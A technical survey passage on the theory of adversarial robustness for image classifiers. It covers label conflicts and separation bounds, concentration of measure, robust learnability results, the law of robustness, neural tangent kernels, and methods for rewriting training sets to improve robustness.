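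When the classes are this far apart, a robust classifier is easy to construct in theory. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest point. As with nearest neighbours, the right class stays nearest after any move of up to $r$ if the classes are more than $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are not inherently in conflict on these datasets. However, their construction requires the distance to every image that each class could contain, and a designer can only measure distances to the training images.

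On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour guarantee makes a new image safe at radius 0.031 if it lies within 0.075 of a training image of its own class. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.475. After shuffling, about nine in ten training images have a different label from a given test image, so the distance to the nearest training image of any kind must be only slightly smaller. A typical test image is therefore several times too far from the training images for the guarantee to apply.

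Even with random labels, the separation of CIFAR-10 is 0.125 (last column of the table), twice the distance an attacker with the usual radius can bridge. The limit for that training set is therefore zero, so some classifier fits it perfectly and robustly, even though no classifier could beat guessing on new images. The same is true of MNIST at a radius of 0.1. A zero limit shows that the labels do not contradict each other at that radius, but it is not evidence that the training set contains enough information to find a robust classifier.

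### Duplicates and wrong labels

Three of SVHN's 73,257 training images were the exceptions. One picture appears twice, labelled as a one and as a five, and another image is plainly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other images are very noisy.

Such mistakes affect the closest-pair bound much more than the transport limit. A single duplicate with two labels reduces the separation to zero. A noise-free Gaussian process then cannot fit the data, because its prediction would have to equal both −1 and +1 at the same input. The transport limit for SVHN at the usual radius hardly changes. Deleting three images removes every conflict, so the limit is at most 3 in 73,257, or 0.004%.

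Even so, the closest opposite pairs are worth inspecting. In a dataset whose classes are otherwise well separated, a pair that is much closer than the rest is likely to be a duplicate or a labelling mistake. A person can often tell which label is wrong, whereas pruning would choose between the two copies arbitrarily. Inspecting these pairs finds a few errors with little effort, but correcting three labels in SVHN will not noticeably change a classifier's robust error. It also misses any mislabelled image that has no near neighbour with the correct label.

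Conflicts at larger radii are concentrated in a few classes. Dai and colleagues computed the limit for every pair of classes. On MNIST at a radius of 3, it was far higher for fours and nines and for sevens and nines than for any other pair. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, it was highest for birds and deer, and also high for birds and frogs and for deer and frogs. A designer who expects large perturbations could inspect these classes first. Deer are the class closest to the others, but a deer image is on average 8.2 away from the nearest image of another class. A conflict between two images that far apart requires a radius of about 4.1, well above the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

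### How fast errors spread

The transport limit allows a classifier to be perfect on unperturbed inputs. Another group of results starts from a classifier that already gets some inputs wrong, say 1%. An attacker succeeds on any input within the perturbation radius of one of these mistakes, so the robust error is at least the share of inputs in the error region after enlarging it by that radius. In some high-dimensional distributions, a small enlargement of any region with 1% of the inputs covers almost all of them. Where this property, called concentration of measure, holds, every classifier with a few errors is vulnerable on almost all inputs.

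In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether real images behave like this by searching for regions that grow as little as possible. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that, with the best choice of boxes, the result converges to the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and images increase together.

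On CIFAR-10, the region they found contained 5.9% of the test images and grew to 18.1% at a radius of 8/255. In a second search, they chose a region whose size was closer to the ordinary error of a well-known adversarially trained network. That region grew from 14.2% to 29.2%, while the network's robust error was 53.0%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the expanded region contained 8.3% of the images and the network's robust error was 10.7%. Concentration might therefore explain most of the network's robust error on MNIST, but much of the error on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

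These figures are not proven limits for real images, because the search is heuristic. A better search might find regions that grow even less, which would leave still more of the error unexplained. The calculation also ignores labels, so it gives the same result whether they are right or wrong. A designer can use it to check whether the distribution of inputs makes vulnerability unavoidable at a given error rate, but not to identify examples to remove.

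Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use the word "concentrated" in almost the opposite sense, for a class that occupies very little of the input space. They proved that if some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$ at an ℓ2 radius of $\varepsilon$, at least one class must have a share $1 - \delta$ of its inputs in a region with volume at most

$$C e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

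where $n$ is the number of features and $C$ is here the volume of the part of input space to which the classifier gives that label. The inputs that an attacker cannot flip lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside this part, and almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves about 4 parts in $10^{14}$ of its volume.

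Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. If each class has at least a share $1 - \delta$ of its inputs in its own region, and at most a share $\gamma$ within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions, some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta + \gamma$. This resembles pruning, with $\delta$ as the share of inputs the designer gives up. They applied the result to the CIFAR-10 test images by keeping only those furthest from their nearest neighbours and measuring the separation of the images they kept. Each choice of how many to keep gives a radius and a robust accuracy that some classifier can achieve on the test images. They note that the result applies only to the images in the calculation, and that the true distribution may be far more complicated.

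In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) bounds the loss of a particular trained model instead of asking whether a good one exists. In the main result, the attacker's budget limits the average distance it moves inputs, so it can move some a long way and leave others alone. For each distance $t$, Chu finds the largest increase in loss that moving any one training example by at most $t$ can cause. The smallest concave curve above these values then bounds the increase in average loss for every budget. The proof doesn't require a finite Lipschitz constant, a differentiable loss, or any assumption about the source of the data.

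A single example can determine the certificate from the concave curve, as it can with the closest-pair bound. Suppose a classifier gets all of its 1,000 training examples right, and an attacker has to move one of them by 0.5 to flip its predicted label and each of the others by 2. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between the distances 0 and 0.5, so the certified maximum error for an average budget of 0.1 is 20%. The attacker does best by flipping the fragile example and using the rest of the budget on the others, which produces an error of only 5.1%. Removing the fragile example would lower the certificate from 20% to 5% if the classifier otherwise stayed the same, while the true worst case would fall from 5.1% to 5.0%.

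If every input instead has its own fixed radius, as in the usual definition of an attack, Chu's bound reduces to the average worst-case loss within that radius. A designer would still have to compute the robust loss, so the theorem doesn't make it easier to choose edits. Chu also derives a generalization bound that requires a transport budget of order $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ examples with $n$ features. Ignoring the constant, this is 0.996 for the CIFAR-10 training set, and a hundred times as many images would only lower it to 0.995.

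### Wrong distance or wrong training

One possible explanation for why classifiers fail where the limit is zero is that pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar images are. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones, so a close neighbour in pixel space carries little information about the class. The three class pairs that Dai and colleagues single out for having the most conflicts also fit this explanation, since birds and deer come first and cats and dogs are not among them. If pixel distance is the wrong measure, a designer should look for close pairs in some other space, such as a network's learned features. Pal and colleagues ran their classifier on features that match human judgments of similarity, but left open whether small changes to an image can cause large changes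 in those features.

Yang and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the data are adequate and the problem lies in training. They trained networks on both the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and reached 99.99% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.031. Standard architectures can therefore represent a classifier that is robust on nearly all of these images. But a network that has seen the test images may have memorised them, so this is weak evidence that training on the training set alone could produce such a classifier.

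In their ordinary experiments, a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified about 93% of its training images correctly under a ten-step gradient attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. At this radius, its error is fairly close to the limit of zero on the images it has seen, and most of the failure appears on new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised robust test accuracy without any change to the dataset, from 48.6% to 52.3% for one version of the TRADES training method on CIFAR-10 and from 54.4% to 62.4% for another version on SVHN. But it made networks trained with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 slightly less robust.

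At larger radii, training also fails to make networks robust on the training images themselves. Dai and colleagues' network had a robust error of 60% on those images, and larger networks helped only at an ℓ2 radius of 1, the smallest radius the researchers tried. Both results support the view that training methods are partly at fault, but they don't show that the data are adequate. Fragile classifiers can also fit well-separated images, and deleting images rules out none of these classifiers and may allow more. To rule them out, a designer needs either additional examples or a training method biased toward smoother functions.

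## Bounds that hold for every distribution

Learning theory studies how many examples a learner needs, and its strongest results hold for every distribution, as long as the training examples and later inputs come from the same one. Two of these results appear to conflict, but both are correct because they define a mistake differently. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, proved that no learner can robustly learn any non-trivial class of rules for all distributions from a reasonable number of examples, even if an attacker can flip only one bit of the input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a learner can do this for every class of finite VC dimension.

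### Two definitions of a mistake

If an attacker changes a picture of a three so much that it becomes an eight, and the classifier answers "eight", Montasser and colleagues count a mistake because they compare the answer with the label of the original picture, as in the usual definition of robust error. Gourdeau and colleagues count the answer as correct because they compare it with the true label of the changed picture.

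Gourdeau and colleagues prefer their definition because the true rule can fail under the usual one but never under theirs. For example, a parity rule labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of those bits changes the label, so even the correct parity rule has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition.

The drawback of their definition is that a learner has to know the labels of inputs that the distribution may never produce. Suppose the label of a string is either its first bit or its second bit, and the two bits always agree in the data. Every training example then fits both rules. An attacker who flips one of these bits reaches an input on which the rules disagree, and any answer there is wrong under one of them. A classifier's robust errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 50%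 or more, however many examples the learner has seen. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every class except the trivial ones. A class is trivial if it contains at most two rules for each input length and, where there are two, they disagree on every input.

Under the usual definition, the same data contain a conflict, because an attacker can turn both 00 and 11 into 01. If these two inputs are equally common, no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. But Montasser and colleagues only require the learner to do almost as well as the best rule in the class. Every rule that copies a single bit has a robust error of 100% here, so any classifier would meet the requirement.

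### Labels for chosen inputs

A designer can choose training examples instead of relying on a random sample. In the two-bit example, adding one training example whose first and second bits differ would settle which rule is correct.

The difference can be large for monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" when every bit in some fixed set is 1. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proved that learning these rules robustly from uniformly random strings takes on the order of $2^\rho$ examples if the attacker can flip $\rho$ bits, or about a million examples for 20 bits. A conjunction of 20 bits is true for only about one random string in a million, so a smaller sample probably contains only "no" examples and reveals little about which bits matter.

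A designer who can choose the strings can identify the rule completely with one example per bit. In each example, that bit is 0 and all the others are 1, so the label is "no" exactly when that bit belongs to the set. For strings of 100 bits, this takes 100 examples, while 100 random ones may reveal almost nothing about the rule. The $2^\rho$ bound applies only to random samples, and it is the same for any two of them.

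Arbitrarily chosen inputs may be meaningless in practice, since most combinations of pixels do not show anything. Gourdeau therefore studied queries restricted to the neighbourhood of training examples. If the learner can only query the labels of nearby inputs, the exponential dependence on $\rho$ remains for conjunctions under the uniform distribution. A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits its current classifier and receives either confirmation that it agrees with the true rule everywhere within some distance of a training example, or a counterexample. Distribution-free robust learning becomes possible when that distance equals the attacker's budget, but remains impossible for a wide variety of classes when the distance is any smaller.

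Each counterexample adds to the training data an input that the current classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training is similar, but it gives the changed input the original label, whereas the query returns its true label. The result supports searching the attacker's whole radius for such inputs, but it can't be used to compare two existing datasets. The query is also hard to answer in practice, because someone has to know the true label of every input in the neighbourhood.

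### A subset that determines the classifier

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. It is 1 for rules that label points on a line as positive above some threshold, and 3 for straight-line boundaries in a plane. In ordinary learning, if the VC dimension is finite, a learner can succeed by picking any classifier in the class that fits the training data well. Montasser and colleagues showed that this method can fail against an attacker even when the VC dimension is finite.

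The construction starts with inputs that are all positive and too far apart for an attacker to move two of them to the same point. Each classifier in the class labels all of these inputs correctly but mislabels perturbed versions of some of them as negative. No two classifiers mislabel the same perturbed input, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. A learner can tell from a sample which classifiers are robust around the inputs in it, but not around the other inputs. For any sample size, and any learner that must pick a classifier from the class, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a classifier with zero robust error.

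A vote solves the problem. In the basic construction, any three members of the class have a majority that is correct everywhere, because no perturbed input fools two of them. The general proof builds such a vote by compression, which means representing the final classifier by a small part of the training set. Let $v$ be the VC dimension and $m$ the number of training examples, and suppose some classifier in the class has no robust errors. The proof then runs as follows:

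1. Consider every subset of a fixed size proportional to $v$, and train a classifier that is robustly correct on each subset.
2. List all perturbed versions of the training examples, keeping only one from each group on which all these classifiers behave identically. The list is then finite.
3. Find a subset whose classifier gets more than two thirds of the list right. Give more weight to the versions it gets wrong, find another subset for the new weights, and repeat.
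4. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct on every version. A small random selection of them still has a correct majority everywhere.

The final vote depends on about $v v^*$ training examples, ignoring constants, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which measures how many ways inputs can divide up the classifiers. $v^*$ is close to $v$ for linear classifiers but can be as large as $2^{v+1} - 1$. The vote is robustly correct on the remaining examples without depending on them, so they act as a test set. If the vote depends on $k$ of the $m$ training examples, its robust error is at most of order $k \log(m)/m$.

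A designer could hardly use this result to select data. The proof shows that suitable subsets exist for every set of weights, but finding them may require a search through all subsets. A training set of 50,000 examples has about $3 \times 10^{40}$ subsets of ten examples alone. The selected examples are also not a good training set in themselves, because the guarantee applies to a vote among classifiers trained on separate small subsets, and a single classifier trained on all of them together could be fragile. Deleting the unselected examples would leave the vote unchanged but remove the evidence that it is robust.

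In this argument, only the size of the compressed set can differ between two training sets of equal size. A random sample that compresses to fewer examples has a tighter guarantee. But a designer cannot tighten the guarantee by editing the data until they compress well, because edited data are no longer a random sample.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the search for subsets altogether. The new method draws random samples with replacement from the training set, trains a classifier robustly on each, and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the vote's robust error is at most of order

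$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The 2019 bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with $v$, whereas this one grows linearly. Each classifier may still have a fault somewhere near a given input, but an attacker now needs a single perturbed input that fools at least half of them.

Sampling with replacement leaves out some examples and repeats others, so this method reweights the data at random. The guarantee is the same whichever examples the samples contain. The number of classifiers in the vote does matter. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that trains fewer than $v^*$ classifiers can fail regardless of how many examples it has.

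When no classifier is perfect, these bounds also depend only on the class, the attacker and the sample size, as in Hanneke and Shaeiri's formula. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) gives a more refined measure that determines exactly which combinations of class and attacker are learnable, and this measure does not depend on the individual examples either. These results therefore cannot be used to rank one random training set above another of the same size, except through the compressed set.

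### The law of robustness

VC bounds are also uninformative for models large enough to fit any data robustly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites an earlier result that a model class that can robustly fit arbitrary labels on any $n$ well-separated inputs with $d$ features has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. Dividing by $n$ examples gives an error bound of order $d$, which is in the thousands for images. Bubeck and Sellke instead asked how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy labels.

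The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures a function's smoothness. It is the most the function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier takes the sign of a score and the score at some input is 1, an attacker has to move the input by at least $1/L$ to flip the label. Fitting +1 and −1 exactly at two examples a distance $\delta$ apart requires an $L$ of at least $2/\delta$. When $\delta$ is the distance between the closest two examples with opposite labels, some function with $L = 2/\delta$ fits every label exactly. The ℓ∞ separation of 0.212 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 9.4 for two-class labels, but a function that achieves it may need an enormous number of parameters.

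Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates smoothness to the number of parameters $p$. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so that even the best prediction from the input has that mean squared error. If a model's training error is at most $\sigma^2 - \eta$, then with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms,

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

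The law requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, or to be a mixture of a limited number of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the distribution. More precisely, for some constant $c$, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

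Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere have this property.

In outline, the proof for random labels of −1 and +1 starts with one function chosen before seeing the data. Because the function is nearly constant, it can be close to at most one of the two labels on most inputs, and the probability of being close to the other is about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The probability that it fits all $n$ labels is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives the law.

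For 50,000 training examples, 3,072 features and 10 million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 3.9. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. Halving the number of examples instead would lower it to 2.8, because fewer noisy labels are easier to fit smoothly, but the resulting classifier would not necessarily be more robust on new inputs.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison is speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and estimated that a robust model needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The experiments measured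 robust accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance, so even a close match would be weak evidence for the law.

### Dropping the assumption

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves two versions that hold for any distribution of inputs in a ball of radius 1. One replaces $\sqrt{nd/p}$ with $\sqrt{n/p}$. The other places no restriction on the model and gives a Lipschitz constant of order $n^{1/d}$. Both still assume noisy labels and a training error below the noise level.

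For the same numbers of examples, features and parameters, the three expressions are:

| Expression | 50,000 examples | 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{nd/p}$, with isoperimetry | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| $\sqrt{n/p}$, any distribution | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| $n^{1/d}$, any distribution and any model | 1.0035 | 1.0033 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that when a dataset is too large for its number of features, shrinking the training set or adding features that spread the examples out may help. For images, their bound gives no reason to do either. Halving the training set lowers $n^{1/d}$ by about 0.0002, and raising $n^{1/d}$ to 2 would take nearly $10^{925}$ images. Adding 3,072 blank pixels to every image would also lower $n^{1/d}$, but it would leave the distances between images unchanged.

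The constants weaken the bounds further. Two inputs in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so any function that fits a positive and a negative label exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. With its constants included, the theorem with $n^{1/d}$ gives a lower bound of at most 0.0013, which is far below this trivial limit. The theorem with $\sqrt{n/p}$ has a factor of 1/32, so it improves on the trivial limit only when there are more than a thousand training examples per parameter.

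Wu and colleagues also proved that, for some distributions, a learner restricted to functions with a given Lipschitz constant needs exponentially many examples to predict well, which counts against using small datasets. With a constant of 1 and 3,072 features, it needs about $10^{924}$ examples. Neither worst case resembles real images. In experiments, including those of Patanè and colleagues on Gaussian processes, more data has mostly improved robustness.

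Some assumption about the distribution seems unavoidable here. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that an elementary inequality already limits how far any function with values between −1 and 1 can deviate from its mean, whether or not the function is smooth. For general distributions in a ball of radius 1, the standard argument from smoothness improves on this bound only when the Lipschitz constant is below 1. If the distribution satisfies isoperimetry, the bound improves for constants up to about $\sqrt{d/c}$, which makes the law informative.

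### From scores to decisions

A Lipschitz constant describes a classifier's score, and multiplying the score by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any decision. Von Berg and colleagues therefore replaced it with class stability, the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. They assume isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers whose logarithm plays the role of $p$. If a classifier's training error is lower than the smallest true error in the class by $\eta$, its stability is at most of order

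$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

apart from a term that shrinks as the number of features grows. A classifier that fits the training data this closely and keeps a large average distance from its boundary therefore needs on the order of $nd$ parameters. For infinite classes such as ordinary neural networks, they proved a similar result with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant.

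They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths, all trained to at least 99% training accuracy. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. In a separate test on Gaussian data, this pattern disappeared when they increased the variance enough to weaken the isoperimetry. The experiments varied model size and the spread of the inputs, so they don't show what happens when someone edits the training set.

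Average distance is also a poor substitute for robust error. If half the inputs are 0.1 from the boundary and the other half are 1.9 from it, the average is 1.0, but an attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 can flip half the predictions.

### The cost of fitting wrong labels

Label noise is the one quantity in the law of robustness that a designer can reduce without discarding data or changing the model. For labels of −1 and +1, if a share $q$ is flipped at random, the noise variance is $4q(1-q)$. A model that fits every label has a training error of zero, so $\eta$ equals $\sigma^2$ and the factor $\eta/\sigma$ is simply $\sigma$. For a two-class problem with the same numbers as before, the bound is then of the following order:

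| Share of labels flipped | $\sigma$ | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| 3.3% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The law has unspecified constants, so its absolute values mean little, but the ratios are informative. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. Correcting labels until only 1% are wrong would lower the bound as much as deleting 69% of the examples.

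This advice also covers the mislabelled images that inspecting the closest opposite pairs would miss. Each one adds noise that a model has to fit, and a model with few parameters may have to become steeper to fit it.

Another option is to leave the wrong labels in place and avoid fitting them. The law applies only when the training error falls below the noise level, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training before that point, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Correcting the labels lets training continue, but it cannot remove the noise from truly ambiguous images. In von Berg and colleagues' version, even clean labels may not be enough, because the smallest true error in the class can be above zero when no classifier in it matches the true rule.

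Cleaner labels make a smooth fit easier but do not guarantee one, and neither do well-separated classes. The law also does not help find wrong labels, because it depends on how much noise there is, not on which labels are wrong.

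## Moving training examples, and the step from kernels to neural networks

The closest-pair theorem covers Gaussian processes, but most attacked classifiers are neural networks. In *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, Maeshima and Otsuka write that their bound also applies to networks, because infinitely wide networks and Bayesian neural networks are Gaussian processes. They did not test a network and list such an experiment as an open problem. If the claim held for ordinary networks, a designer could use the distances between training images to decide which ones to move before training anything.

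### Infinitely wide networks

A neural network with random weights computes a random function. As its layers get wider, each output becomes a sum of more small random contributions. In the limit, the outputs at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture and the activation function. A Bayesian neural network conditions this distribution on the training examples instead of choosing one set of weights. Drawing one network from the conditioned distribution and taking the sign of its output gives the sampling classifier in the theorem. The bound applies to that network under the same conditions as before.

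Engineers usually start from one random set of weights and follow the gradient of the loss. A different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes what this produces. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, give it for a network with output $f(x;\theta)$ and weights $\theta$ as

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top \, \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

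Two inputs are similar if a change in the weights that raises the output at one also raises it at the other. Suppose training minimises half the squared error. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the output at $x$ by about

$$-\eta \sum_i k(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i;\theta) - y_i\bigr),$$

so each training example affects the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its similarity. In an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights, each weight moves so little that $k$ stays constant throughout training, and the steps add up to a closed form. If the output starts at zero, the trained network computes $k_*^\top K^{-1} y$, which is also the mean of a noise-free Gaussian process.

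Such a network outputs a single score with no variance, so the theorem's percentages don't apply to it. Only the yes-or-no guarantee can apply, and it holds as long as the two-example mean exceeds ε, the allowance for the rest of the training set.

The neural tangent kernel makes a small ε unlikely. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, and no bias terms. The theorem requires every input to have the same similarity to itself, so the network must first scale each image to length 1. For two images at an angle $\varphi$, the kernel is then

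$$k(\varphi) = \frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi},$$

scaled so that identical images have a similarity of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two images are at most 90 degrees apart, and their similarity is never below 0.16. By comparison, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 5 has a similarity of 0.0003 at a distance of 20. With the network's kernel, no training image is ever far enough away to ignore.

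### Networks of ordinary width

The equivalence also requires lazy training, which *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) describes as reaching zero training loss while the network's parameters barely change. Networks of ordinary width generally learn by changing their features instead. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) describes a first stage of training in which the kernel adapts to the task and a second in which it stays nearly fixed. It also cites experiments in which adversarial training reached a different kernel than ordinary training did, and much faster. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine which training examples end up close together.

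For example, suppose one opposite pair differs by 1 in its first input feature and another differs by 3 in its second. If training makes the hidden layer multiply the first feature by 30 and divide the second by 10, the pairs end up 30 and 0.3 apart. A designer who had moved the first pair apart before training would have chosen the wrong pair. Moving an example can also change what the network learns, and therefore the distances between all the other examples.

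Training a network in the lazy regime would keep its kernel fixed, but doesn't seem to make it robust. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that wide networks in this regime remain vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step, even when theory guarantees that they generalise well. Any valid upper bound on that attack's success must therefore be correspondingly high.

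### Distances between learned features

A designer could train the network first, fit a Gaussian process to the features in its last hidden layer, and apply the bound to those features. The bound would then use distances between features, but the attacker still changes the image. If the map $g$ from images to features has Lipschitz constant $L$, a change of length $r$ in the image moves the features by at most $Lr$.

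Suppose $L$ is 50 and the closest opposite pair is 10 apart in feature space. The guarantee fails once the features can move half that distance, or 5, so it covers only image changes shorter than 0.1. An attacker with the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 could move the features by up to 25. A proven constant of 50 is not unusual, since ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 1.48 can together stretch them by 50. The actual stretch near a given image may be far smaller, but the bound can't use a smaller constant until someone proves that it holds.

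Making the features larger does not help, because it increases $L$ by the same factor. More generally, if two images are $d$ apart, their features can be at most $Ld$ apart. Writing $D$ for the distance between the features, the guaranteed radius satisfies

$$\frac{D}{2L} \le \frac{d}{2}.$$

At a training example, a feature-space guarantee of this kind never gives a larger radius than the rule that an attacker must cover half the distance between the images. If the two images in the example are 8 apart, that rule gives a radius of 4, while the features give 0.1.

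Learned features could still help with new images. If a new image's features lie at distance $t$ from those of a training image in its own class, and ε is zero, the label cannot change while

$$Lr < \frac{D}{2} - t.$$

Typical CIFAR-10 test images are too far from the training images for the corresponding pixel-space guarantee to cover them. A good feature map brings images of the same class together, so $t$ becomes small compared with $D$. With $L = 50$, $D = 10$ and $t = 2$, the guaranteed radius is 0.06, which is small but nonzero. However, the designer can measure these distances only after training, and so can no longer use the bound to assess a dataset in advance.

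Some networks limit the distortion by design and end in a Gaussian-process layer. Their usual purpose is to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which they can do only if such inputs don't land on top of the training examples in feature space. One way to build them is from blocks that compute $x + h(x)$, where $h$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1. Each block then multiplies any distance by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. Over ten blocks, the limits are:

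| $c$ in each block | Most that ten blocks can shrink a distance | Most that ten blocks can stretch a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | to 0.1% | 58 times |
| 0.1 | to 35% | 2.6 times |
| 0.05 | to 60% | 1.6 times |

At $c = 0.5$, the network preserves distances only very loosely, and the stretch is worse than in the example above. At $c = 0.1$, a change of 0.5 in the image moves the features by at most 1.3, small enough for a useful guarantee if the classes are 10 apart. But distances between features then have to stay fairly close to pixel distances. The features can improve the ratio of $D$ to $t$ by at most a factor of 7.4, and only if the network stretches exactly the directions that separate the classes and shrinks those that don't. On CIFAR-10, where pixel distance carries little information about the class, that may not be enough for an accurate classifier.

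### A training set made from a robust network

Other researchers have tried to rewrite the training images, without using the distances, so that ordinary training gives a robust network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from the idea that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. Ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the label, so they tried to build a dataset in which only robust features predict it.

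They adversarially trained a network and let $g$ be its last hidden layer. For each CIFAR-10 training image $x$, they picked a starting image at random, regardless of its class, and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The finished image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. It has nearly the same robust features as $x$, while any other patterns left over from the starting image have no systematic relation to the label.

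A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way correctly classified 85.4% of the original test images. Under a gradient attack, its accuracy was 48.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 21.9% at 0.5. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset from an ordinary network instead, the new network had almost no robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the first network's weights.

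The method needs a network that is already robust, so a designer still has to use adversarial training. It also replaces every image in the training set, so it does not identify which few examples to move.

### A training set designed with a kernel

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe tried to do without the robust network by using the neural tangent kernel. For a kernel classifier, the prediction after training is an explicit formula in the training images, so one can differentiate the loss with respect to the images themselves. *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression* (2020) had used this to create small synthetic training sets, much as an optimiser places the inducing points of a Gaussian process. Tsilivis and colleagues added an attacker:

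1. Take a sample of training images as the first version of the new dataset, $(X_S, y_S)$.
2. Draw a second sample, $(X_T, y_T)$, and perturb its images within the chosen radius to raise the loss of the kernel classifier fitted to the new dataset. Call the perturbed images $\tilde{X}_T$.
3. Change the images and labels of the new dataset by a gradient step that lowers the loss on the perturbed sample, $\|y_T - K(\tilde{X}_T, X_S)\,K(X_S, X_S)^{-1} y_S\|_2$, or a similar loss.
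4. Repeat until accuracy under attack on held-out images stops improving.

In the first results, a kernel classifier's accuracy on MNIST under a gradient attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 rose from 0.07% with the original images to 42.9% with 40,000 rewritten ones, while its ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A convolutional kernel reached 76.6% with only 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best kernel classifier had 60.1% ordinary accuracy and 36.3% under attack. Datasets from the original method, which does not include an attacker, gave no robustness.

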